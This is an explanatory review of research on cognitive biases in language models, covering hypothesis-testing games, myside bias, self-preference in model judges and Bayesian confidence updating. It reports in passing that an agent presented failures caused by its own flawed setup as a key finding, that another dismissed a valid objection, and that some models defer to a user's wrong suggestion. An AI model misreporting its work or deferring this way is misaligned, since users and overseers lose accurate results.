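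Success rates with plain instructions ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 80% for QwQ-32B. A higher I:C was again associated with more success. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 25% to 50% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 64% to 57%. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't use thinking mode, solved 78% of games, while the DeepSeek reasoning model built on it solved only 41%.

In this game, a test counts as incompatible if the guess predicts that the machine will stay off. Such a test disproves the guess if the machine turns on, but a test where the guess predicts that the machine will turn on can also disprove it, if the machine stays off.

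### A test that should pass can still fail

Klayman and Ha had made this point about the 2-4-6 task in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They call a test positive if the guess predicts a "yes" and negative if it predicts a "no". Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess is wrong.

Suppose a player guesses "increasing by two", but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower. The player tries 1, 3, 5, expecting a "yes", and hears "no", which refutes the guess. Negative tests couldn't refute it, because any set that doesn't go up in twos also breaks the true rule and gets the expected "no". Wason deliberately set up the opposite situation, in which the true rule is broader than the guesses that come to mind and only negative tests can refute them.

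Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better bet. Imagine 1,000 possible cases, of which the true rule covers 100. The guess also covers 100, and 50 of these are right. A random test inside the guess refutes it 50% of the time. Outside the guess there are 900 cases, only 50 of which fit the true rule, so a random test there refutes the guess less than 6% of the time. If the rule and the guess each cover a share *b* of all cases, then

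(chance that a positive test refutes the guess) / (chance that a negative test does) = (1 − *b*) / *b*

Positive tests therefore refute a wrong guess more often than negative tests do whenever *b* is below one half. Klayman and Ha think that people mostly investigate fairly rare things, such as a disease, and that their guesses often cover about the right number of cases. A doctor checking whether a set of risk factors predicts a rare disease will learn more from people who have those factors than from the much larger group who don't.

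This is a serious problem for I:C as a measure of open-mindedness. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are "generally broad". Some are, such as "at least one odd", which fits seven sets out of eight, but "all cube numbers" fits only about one in 11,000 of the sets in the range they used. If a model sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "all positive" when the rule is "all prime", only sets that fit its guess, such as 4, 6, 8, can show that the guess is wrong. A model that ran only those tests would have an I:C of zero until it changed its guess.

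A high I:C isn't necessarily good either. If a model guesses that all three numbers end in 1 and then proposes numbers at random, 999 sets in 1,000 won't fit its guess, so it will get a very high I:C without having thought about what to test. The score also doesn't show whether a model challenged its guess deliberately or by mistake. In one of the researchers' examples, a model guessed that all the numbers were prime and then proposed 2, 4, 35. It may have been looking for a counterexample, or it may have tried to write down three primes and failed.

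I:C measures how often a model tests cases outside its current guess. This is useful to know in games where first guesses tend to be too narrow, and the link with success suggests that such tests mattered in these games. A better measure of actively open-minded thinking would count the tests that had a good chance of proving the model's guess wrong.

### Newer models

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed their version of the game, *FALSIFYBENCH*, with this objection in mind. It uses words instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about 2-4-6 in training. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The examples all come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so a natural first guess is too narrow and the player needs negative tests to find that out. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to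 20 turns.

GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of games. Only 27.3% of its tests were positive, an I:C of roughly 2.7. That is about four times Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure in the number game, although the two games are too different for an exact comparison. Among models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models solved 41% of games. Across all 12 models, those that made a larger share of positive tests tended to solve far fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). However, reasoning did not guarantee success, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, solved only 12%.

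This can be consistent with the finding that thinking mode doesn't raise I:C, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size, age and training. Something in how developers train the stronger reasoning models may encourage negative tests, even if writing out more reasoning doesn't. The game nearly always rewards negative tests, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.2-Chat would switch to positive tests when its guess was too broad.

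### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, deciding what to do next from the results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 53% of the records, an agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. On tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution, this happened in 63% of records. Only 26% of records showed an agent revising a belief because a result refuted it.

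These figures rely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step of an agent's reasoning. They are also hard to interpret without knowing what the agent should have done, since an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, avoided this problem by simulating invented organisms. Each organism has 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, that makes its visible traits abnormal. An agent can raise, lower or block genes, switch on outside signals, and observe the effects. It then has to name the fault and propose a repair. The researchers can simulate every fault and every experiment, so they know which experiments would give different results under the true fault than under a rival fault that explains the same symptoms. This is close to the approach Klayman and Ha's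 argument supports, because it classifies a test by whether it can distinguish between the rival faults, regardless of the result the agent expects.

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, chose such decisive experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% if they had chosen at random. The agents ran at least one decisive experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those. Sessions with more experiments than usual for the model produced a correct diagnosis slightly less often (26%) than the rest (29%). The direction of the search mattered more than the amount, as Baron's theory would suggest.

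The low rate of decisive experiments doesn't prove that the agents were unwilling to challenge their ideas, because the researchers identified those experiments using knowledge the agents didn't have. The researchers also gave the models complete records of earlier investigations and asked them to choose between two possible faults. When the records stated what each fault predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right fault at least 88% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, this fell to between 51% and 74%. A model that can't work out what rival explanations predict will struggle to choose a test between them, even if it is open-minded.

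Asking agents to write down objections to their conclusions may not be enough either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that declared a hypothesis refuted because no method exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had simulated itself. The agent rightly asked whether its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with three arguments that didn't address it, even though accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of its simulated data. Counting the objections that agents raise would still have given this agent credit. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this.

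### Agents that choose their own searches

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on a common use of assistants, looking things up. They gave the models questions about fictional people and events, a small collection of documents, and eight tool calls to search or read them. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The researchers checked whether the model's searches turned up any document supporting the right answer, and whether its final answer was correct.

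The wrong suggestion cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points and the share of runs in which its searches found any counter-evidence by 41 points. Xiao and Yu detected no such harm to Claude Opus 5, so not all recent models have this weakness. Because the hypothesis came from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol's drop may partly reflect deference to the user rather than attachment to its own idea.

Poor searching doesn't explain every wrong answer. With the wrong suggestion, accuracy fell by 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21 points for GLM-5, even though both models found counter-evidence as often as they did without the suggestion.

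## Do AI models judge evidence by which side it supports?

Many language models keep an earlier answer after a new fact has shown it to be wrong, and many rate their own writing more favourably than other judges do. Psychologists use the term "myside bias" for bias towards opinions that people care about and want to be true, so neither habit quite fits. Research on people shows how to test for myside bias and suggests why AOT questionnaires fail to predict who avoids it.

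### Myside bias and belief bias

The simplest test of myside bias counts arguments. People list their thoughts on a disputed question, as in the Perkins experiment, and their score is the number of arguments for their own side minus the number against it. Some of the difference may not be due to bias, because people often take a side after hearing more arguments for it.

Researchers can also supply the arguments and ask people how strong each one is. Someone who favours higher petrol taxes might give 8 out of 10 to an argument for them and 4 to an argument against. But the first argument could be better, so it helps to check whether people on opposite sides rate the same argument differently.

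A stricter test keeps everything about a study the same except the direction of its result. Suppose people read about a study of crime in cities that did or didn't ban carrying handguns. Half read that crime fell more in the cities with a ban, and half read that it fell more in the cities without one. The number of cities, the methods and the size of the difference are the same in both versions. If supporters of gun control call the study sound when it favours a ban and flawed when it doesn't, and opponents do the reverse, the study's quality can't explain why their judgments change.

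Belief bias is a different error, in which knowledge of the world gets in the way of judging logic. People can make it even when they don't care about the subject. Stanovich and Toplak give this example: all living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things. The argument sounds valid because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If you replace "roses" with "steam engines", the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that steam engines are living things.

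### Why AOT scores don't predict myside bias

AOT scores predict belief bias and most of the other reasoning errors that psychologists have tested, but not myside bias. In their review, Stanovich and Toplak describe a 2003 study of their own in which people listed arguments on several issues. People gave more arguments for their own side, but the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their AOT scores. In 2007, Macpherson and Stanovich measured the bias in the arguments people produced and in the way people evaluated evidence. They compared each measure with AOT and with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking, and none of the four correlations was significant.

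Other laboratories got similar results. Kahan and Corbin found in 2016 that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed about climate change more than those with low scores, the opposite of what one would expect. Two years later, Stenhouse and colleagues found that high scorers were neither further apart nor closer together than low scorers. When Eichmeier and Stenhouse had people rate the strength of arguments, AOT scores again did not predict who favoured their own side. Although conservatives tend to score somewhat lower than liberals on AOT scales, they don't show more myside bias.

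These findings are awkward because Baron describes AOT as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call them an "embarrassment" for that view and admit that they also fit badly with their own view.

Stanovich and Toplak's main explanation is that myside bias involves convictions, which people hold with emotion and treat as part of who they are. They ask the reader to imagine another planet, Zircan, that is just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would readily accept this, but would argue if told that people on Zircan consider the left-handed morally inferior. A belief about the colour of roses is testable, because observation can settle it. Convictions tend to grow out of what Stanovich and Toplak call distal beliefs, which facts can influence but not verify. For example, one can look up whether health care is the second-largest item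 in the US federal budget, but figures cannot settle whether Americans spend too much on it. The detachment that helps someone with a logic puzzle may be far too weak to make them hold a conviction less firmly.

People may also not notice that they have an opinion to set aside. In the Linda problem, most people sense a conflict between the description and the logic. Someone listing arguments about abortion may feel no such conflict, and so see no reason to override their first impressions, even if they are willing to.

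Another explanation concerns consistency. People who are very one-sided on one topic tend not to be especially one-sided on another, whereas some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the bias may belong more to beliefs than to people. If so, a questionnaire about people could hardly predict it. As a rough guide, the correlation between two measures can't exceed

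√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Weak correlations between AOT and bias on a few topics can't rule out a link, because a test on one topic may be a poor measure of a general tendency toward bias. If bias on one topic correlated with bias on another at a hypothetical .05, a one-topic test would measure that tendency with a reliability of only .05. Even if AOT perfectly matched the tendency, an AOT scale with a reliability of .84 would correlate with the test at no more than about .20. Averaging over 20 topics would raise that ceiling to about .66, so a test of a language model should cover many topics.

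Baron's simpler explanation is that the questionnaire measures which standards people endorse, and people don't always meet those standards. In a passage that Stanovich and Toplak quote, he writes that people "may have gaps when they are strongly committed to a particular view". This is plausible, but if it is right, the questionnaire is least useful on politics and social policy, where one would most want to know who is open-minded.

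An AI model's good performance on logic puzzles or neutral factual questions may be a poor guide to how it treats evidence on abortion or immigration.

### When it makes sense to favour one's own side

Some myside bias may not be a mistake. Stanovich and Toplak mention one defence of it, that beliefs can help or harm the people who hold them whether or not they are true. For instance, a belief might be worth keeping because it brings comfort or the approval of friends. This defence hardly applies to an assistant whose users want accurate answers.

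A better defence is that people should use what they already know to judge new evidence. If a study reports that smoking prevents lung cancer, a sensible reader suspects the study. Bayes' rule supports this reaction. Suppose that a reader is 90% sure that a drug works, and that a new trial has an even chance of being sound. To keep things simple, a sound trial always gives the right answer and a flawed one gives either answer at random. The chance that the trial will report that the drug works is

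0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Sound trials account for 0.45 of that 0.70, so after a favourable report the trial is 64% likely to be sound. The chance of an unfavourable report is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

Sound trials account for 0.05 of that 0.30, so the trial is now 17% likely to be sound. The reader has good reason to trust the same trial almost four times as much when its result matches what they already believe.

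The reader should still become less confident that the drug works. An unfavourable report is three times as likely if the drug doesn't work (0.75) as if it does (0.25), so the odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and confidence from 90% to 75%. It would be a mistake to lower the probability that the trial is sound from 50% to 17% because of its result, and then use the 17% when updating on that same result. Confidence would then fall only to about 87%, because the reader would have used their prior twice, once to discredit the trial and once to resist its result.

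The defence also assumes that the reader had good grounds for the 90%. If the figure came from earlier trials, it is a legitimate guide to the new one, but if it came from hope or loyalty, the reader carries the error into their judgement of the next piece of evidence. This is a particular problem for convictions, which often come from a person's general worldview and from what their parents and peers believed.

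### What counts as a model's side?

A language model can have something like a side, even without the social ties or upbringing that influence people. It may have a default stance, meaning the position it usually takes when a question is worded neutrally. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), a study of political questions, tests whether a model keeps its initial stance when given opposing arguments. It also tests whether models take consistent stances at all, which is sensible because a model that supports rent control in half of its replies and opposes it in the other half has no default side to favour.

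A model's side could also be an answer it gave earlier in the conversation, a piece of work it produced, or a role assigned in the prompt, such as defence lawyer. A model that argues one-sidedly in that role is mostly following instructions, because a defence lawyer who gave equal space to the prosecution's case would be doing the job badly.

Researchers sometimes use "confirmation bias" both for a model favoring its own side and for a model favoring the user's opinion. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), for example, uses "confirmation bias effect" for a model's tendency to agree with a belief stated in the prompt, such as "I personally believe that…", which is closer to sycophancy.

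### Keeping an earlier answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models give up a conclusion when a new fact defeats it. In everyday terms, a model might read that birds normally fly and that Pip is a bird, and conclude that Pip flies. Then it learns that Pip is a penguin. The benchmark uses made-up words such as "Kitylu" in place of birds and penguins, so a model can't answer from memory or show belief bias.

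The 900 conversations contain 18,390 questions. Some conversations use chains of general rules with exceptions and with sources of differing reliability, which the researchers call default reasoning. Others use hierarchies of categories, where a member inherits the properties of its group unless something blocks them. After each new fact, the model judges whether the conclusion holds, answering yes, no or unknown. A program works out the correct answer from the rules.

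The researchers looked at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy after two kinds of new fact:

bias gap = accuracy when the fact supports the conclusion − accuracy when the fact defeats it

The table gives the gap in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model kept its initial answer in default-reasoning conversations where the correct answer changed.

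| Model | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance | Kept initial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 | 12% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 | 3% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −1 | 31 | 3% |

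GPT-5.1 was correct about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its "yes", but only 3.5% of the time when the fact defeated it. Thinking mode almost eliminated this accuracy gap in Qwen3-32B, but reasoning before answering doesn't always do so. GPT-5-mini also reasons first, and it had a 67-point gap with default reasoning.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias and find it in nearly every model. Models do often fail to withdraw a conclusion, but the results don't establish why. A program that always repeated its last answer would have a gap of 100 points, and so would one that always said "yes", because both kinds of turn start from a "yes". The test would be more useful if it included turns where the model had said "no" and a new fact restored the conclusion. Working out the effect of an exception may also be harder than accepting a confirmation. The improvement with thinking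 mode fits that explanation, since extra reasoning should help with a hard problem.

One result seems to point the other way. In default reasoning, the researchers also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. When a fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly classified it as weakening in 95% of cases but gave the right yes-or-no answer in only 20%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. The researchers call this pattern "know-but-don't-output".

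That description is probably too generous for Llama. When a conclusion had already failed and the model read an irrelevant fact in negative wording, it answered "weakened" 84% of the time, almost as often as when "weakened" was correct. It may have been reacting to words like "not". The disposition also isn't very stable, because it can appear or disappear with the order of two questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising a weakening fact fell from 97% to 26%. Reversing the order also raised Gemma-4-MoE's bias gap in default reasoning from about zero to 26 points.

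### A much more flattering result

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about confirmation bias. The study tested 45 models for eight biases, using scenarios that psychologists helped write. The confirmation bias test has 20 basic scenarios, each with 25 variations and five levels of detail, for a total of 2,500 prompts. A model's resistance score is the share of its answers that don't show the bias.

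Across the models, resistance to confirmation bias averaged between 0.87 and 0.90, depending on the level of detail. At every level, the models resisted it more than any of the other seven biases. Their resistance to judging people by stereotypes was between 0.40 and 0.51. For resistance to confirmation bias, GPT-4.1 scored 0.992, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.864, and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.403.

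Llama-3.1-70B, which was tested in both studies, resisted confirmation bias 99% of the time here but withdrew a defeated conclusion only 15% of the time in default reasoning. The two tests evidently measure different things. In Knipper and colleagues' example of a confirmation item, the reader has a fever and a sore throat and thinks it is probably flu. A doctor says it might be strep throat, but it's too early to tell. Asking for flu medicine counts as biased. The prompt supplies the belief in flu, so a model has no earlier answer to defend and can avoid the biased choice by deferring to the doctor. The score also counts irrelevant answers as resistance, because it subtracts only the biased ones.

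High scores on such items therefore show that a model can recognise a textbook case of jumping to conclusions, but they are weak evidence of how it handles its own conclusions.

### Preferring its own work

Developers and companies often use one model to grade the output of others, so it matters whether a model favours its own writing. This also matters for agents, because an agent that prefers its own work may miss its mistakes.

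In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's regular work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra may have been lenient towards its own evidence, or it may judge all evidence this poorly. Giving it the same experiment under someone else's name would help distinguish the two.

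An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) describes a more direct test, a hiring experiment in which models screened résumés. Even when the researchers controlled for content quality, the models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, with a bias of 68% to 88% across major models.

In such comparisons, it is hard to tell which text was really better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside models give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so when the researchers removed the grading criteria.

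The judges favoured their own answers even without being told which ones were theirs. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias slightly, by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in the same family by about as much as their own. These results make loyalty an unlikely explanation. A model's training shapes both how it writes and what it rates highly, so its own answers are likely to have the qualities it rates highly.

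A model's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. If a model gets a hard maths problem wrong, it will probably also be bad at judging which of two answers is right, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using answers from models of similar ability as a baseline. On one set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, significant self-preference remained in 7 of the 11 models.

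Not all models favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. On its scale, where zero means no bias, LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most self-favouring at 0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most self-critical at −0.229. The medical study found self-preference in every judge, but it used different models, tasks and measures. Marking down one's own work is no fairer than marking it up, so training a model simply to be harsher on itself could replace one bias with the other.

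### Reversing the conclusion for an assistant

None of these experiments shows whether a model judges a study by its conclusion. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Models rated their agreement with texts while the researchers varied the stated author. Mistral's model agreed more with texts when told it had written them, while Grok 2 agreed less with texts attributed to itself. For statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, the researchers compared ratings when the statements were attributed to a Chinese source, a neutral source or no source. But the experiment changed the stated source of a text, not its conclusion, and a source can be legitimate evidence about reliability.

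A reversed-conclusion test would present the same study with different results. A researcher could first ask an assistant many times, in neutral wording, whether banning phones raises school marks, to find out which way it leans. The researcher would then write three versions of a one-page summary of an invented study of 40 schools. In the first, marks rise by four points more in schools with a ban, and in the second, they rise by four points more in schools without one. The third leaves out the result. The assistant would rate the quality of the study's method from 0 to 100, seeing each version in a separate conversation.

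People on opposite sides of an issue can serve as a check on each other, but a model usually has only one default stance. It might give a low rating to the study against phone bans because it dislikes studies in which a policy fails, whatever the policy. The researcher should therefore include issues where the model leans towards "no". Here are some made-up ratings:

| Question | Model's leaning | Study agrees | Result left out | Study disagrees | Gap |
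|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do phone bans raise school marks? | Yes | 74 | 70 | 58 | 16 |
| Does homework help seven-year-olds? | No | 71 | 68 | 61 | 10 |
| Does a four-day week cut output? | No | 70 | 69 | 66 | 4 |
| Do free school meals raise attendance? | Yes | 77 | 73 | 67 | 10 |
| Average | | 73 | 70 | 63 | 10 |

The bias score is the average rating when the study agrees with the model minus the average when it disagrees:

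73 − 63 = 10

The model rates studies 3 points higher when it agrees with the result than when no result is given, and 7 points lower when it disagrees. Most of the bias therefore comes from marking down studies it disagrees with.

Four topics are too few to estimate the score precisely. Treated as a sample of all the topics that could have been chosen, they give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18. Asking each question a thousand times would measure the gaps on these four topics more precisely, but it wouldn't show how large the gap is on other topics. With 40 topics and a similar spread of gaps, the interval would shrink to about 8 to 12.

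The same design can test whether it matters how the assistant came to be on a side. If the score rises from 10 to 15 when the assistant first writes an essay defending its view, committing to that view adds 5 points. If the score rises from 10 to 40 when the prompt assigns the assistant the role of a campaigner, the extra 30 points probably reflect obedience to the prompt. The prompt has to leave out the user's own opinion, or the test will also measure sycophancy.

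The wording of the question matters just as much. If the researcher asks how likely the study is to be sound, a rational reader in the drug example could give 64% to one version and 17% to the other, a gap of 47 points. An assistant that scored 10 might then be making too little use of what it already knew. If the researcher asks only about the method and describes it in full, a rational reader's gap is close to zero.

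Researchers can also get a clear standard by planting a flaw in the summary. For example, it could mention that the schools whose marks rose more had also hired extra teachers that year, which undermines both versions equally. If the assistant points this out in 85 of 100 conversations when the conclusion goes against its leaning, but in only 55 of 100 when the conclusion favors it, the 30-point difference is hard to defend. A busy person may have good reason to save their scrutiny for surprising results, but an assistant can check a one-page summary for flaws with almost no effort, whichever way the study came out.

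## Do AI models change their confidence by the right amount?

AI models often change their confidence by the wrong amount. Many language models lose far too much confidence when another model disagrees with them, but become too sure of an answer just because they can see that they gave it. Some newer models adjust their confidence by almost exactly the right amount when a problem states all the probabilities, but everyday questions rarely do.

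If researchers know how strong a piece of evidence is, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a model's confidence should change, then compare that with how much it did change. Otherwise, they can still look for patterns in the model's changes of confidence that an ideal reasoner would never show.

### Advice from a second model

Kumaran and colleagues compared models with an ideal reasoner in an experiment similar to the Rome and New York example. The model picks one of two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculate its confidence from its answer probabilities, which they first adjust to bring them closer to its actual accuracy. In a second turn, the model receives a message from an adviser model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser agrees, disagrees, or gives an answer that the model can't see. The model then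 gives its final answer. The adviser doesn't exist, so the researchers can choose its answer and accuracy freely.

The second turn also showed the model either its own first answer or "xx" in its place. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember what they had said. A language model's only record of its first answer is the text it is given, so the researchers could remove the answer while keeping their own record of the model's confidence in it.

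The study mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when it could. In some conditions the adviser's answer was hidden, so the model had nothing new to learn. Its confidence was then almost exactly right if its own first answer was also hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if that answer was visible.

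The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An earlier answer might carry a little information, since a model can answer differently on different attempts. But if Gemma had been treating the answer as evidence, the same answer from a similar model should have had an effect too. Gemma also wasn't simply copying whatever answer it saw. In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, it abandoned a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time.

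### How an overreaction flips the answer

The researchers then divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required. With the first answer hidden, the ratio averaged 1.095 for supporting advice, which is nearly right, and 2.58 for opposing advice. With the first answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after they subtracted the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer.

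In the earlier example, an assistant was 75% sure of Rome when an adviser with 70% accuracy said New York. Applying Gemma's average ratios to that case gives:

| | Change in confidence (points) | Final confidence in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | −18.75 | 56.3% |
| First answer hidden | 2.58 × −18.75 = −48.4 | 26.6% |
| First answer visible | 2.0 × −18.75 + 21 = −16.5 | 58.5% |

The assistant would follow an adviser less reliable than itself and switch to New York if its first answer were hidden. If it could see that answer, it would stay with Rome at close to the right confidence, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. Similarly, in the real data, Gemma's confidence ended up only about 9 points too high on average when it could see its answer and received opposing advice. A study of ordinary conversations, where earlier answers are always visible, could easily miss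 both errors.

Some of the gap between 2.58 and 1.095 may arise because confidence that starts at 75% can fall by 75 points but rise by only 25. If a model always adopted the answer of an adviser who is right 70% of the time, and did so with complete certainty, its ratio would be 4 for opposing advice (75/18.75) and 2 for supporting advice (25/12.5), even though it trusted the adviser equally in both cases.

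The results for weak advisers are harder to explain away. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should have no effect. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless it had been at least 77% confident in its own. With an adviser that was 70% accurate, an ideal reasoner would switch only if it had been less than 70% confident, but Gemma usually switched unless it had been more than 96% confident.

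GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview was reluctant to abandon its answers when it could see them, but the researchers couldn't check its confidence because they had no access to its answer probabilities. They suggest that training on people's ratings may make models too deferential when contradicted, though they didn't test this. The advice in their experiments came from another model with a stated accuracy, rather than from a user with an opinion.

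### A test that needs no right answers

Most evidence doesn't come with a stated accuracy, and many questions have no agreed answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs neither, based on the idea that if you can predict which way your confidence will move, you should already have moved it that way.

Consider the assistant before it hears from the adviser. It is 75% sure of Rome, so it should expect the adviser to say Rome with a probability of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. That would raise its confidence to 87.5%. The other 40% of the time, the adviser will say New York and its confidence should fall to 56.25%. On average, its confidence will be

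0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 56.25% = 75%

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The assistant knows that its confidence will change, and even that a rise is more likely than a fall, but the possible falls are larger and the two balance out.

To test a model, researchers record its confidence in many statements before and after it thinks about them. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting confidence. The Martingale score, *M*, is the slope of that line:

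*M* = Σ (change − average change) × (prior − average prior) / Σ (prior − average prior)²

Here is a made-up example with four statements:

| Statement | Prior | Posterior | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | +10 |

The average prior is 50% and the average change is zero, so

*M* = (300 − 50 − 50 + 300) / (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) = 500/2,000 = 0.25

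For every 10 points of extra prior confidence, the change in confidence is 2.5 points higher on average. The model's confidence in statements 2 and 3 moved towards the middle, but overall it moved towards whichever side the model already favored. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. A negative score means the model tends to move away from the side it first favored.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference had accepted a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step ("chain of thought") and received no new evidence as they did so. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed after each step.

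With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. The instructions included a prompt to think critically and one to defend the existing view. With neither prompt, all 18 scores were positive, and 17 were too far from zero to be likely by chance. Across all 54 combinations, the score averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A score of 0.103 means that in a single reasoning step, a statement starting at 80% gains about 6 points relative to one starting at 20%. This drift can add up over a long answer.

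DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group that its developer had trained to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment.

Models with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. On the fitted line, a model with a score of about 0.04 did slightly worse than someone who gave every event a 50% chance. The researchers found no such link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. Accuracy can't be checked for contested opinions, which have no answer key. The evidence that entrenchment does harm therefore comes from forecasts, where the models were least entrenched.

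### What the score can miss

In one of the study's more hopeful results, two copies of a model debated a forecast, and none of the 18 scores differed significantly from the ideal score of zero. But a model that never changes its mind also scores zero, and the debates moved expressed beliefs much less than ordinary reasoning did. The models may have been fairer, or they may only have changed their beliefs less.

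The score can also miss an overreaction that is equally strong in both directions. Suppose the assistant always moves twice as far as it should. After hearing from the adviser, it is either 100% or 37.5% sure of Rome, and its average confidence is still 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 75%. Researchers would have to follow it for several steps to see that its large moves tend to reverse. The score does detect an overreaction that is stronger in one direction. With Gemma's ratios of 2.58 and 1.095, average confidence would fall from 75% to about 64%. If half the statements in a set had priors of 75% and half had priors of 25%, the score would be about −0.45.

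A model that starts out too cautious can look entrenched. Suppose a model knows enough to be 90% sure of one claim and 10% sure of another, but starts by saying 70% and 30%. If reasoning moves it to 90% and 10%, its high prior goes up and its low prior goes down, which gives a score of 1. The model could have given the better figures at the start, but its reasoning corrected the mistake. He et al. found that reasoning brought beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of the drift may be this sort of correction. But initial caution alone wouldn't explain why higher scores went with worse forecasts.

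It is also unclear whose beliefs the study measured. GPT-4o, the judge, was told to give the probability according to "your assessment as an independent third-party observer", so its ratings may reflect how far the reasoning persuaded it as well as what the reasoning expressed. Those ratings correlated well with the ratings of other models and two people, but the same text could have persuaded all of them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids using a judge by asking questions with a fixed set of answers and calculating the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities.

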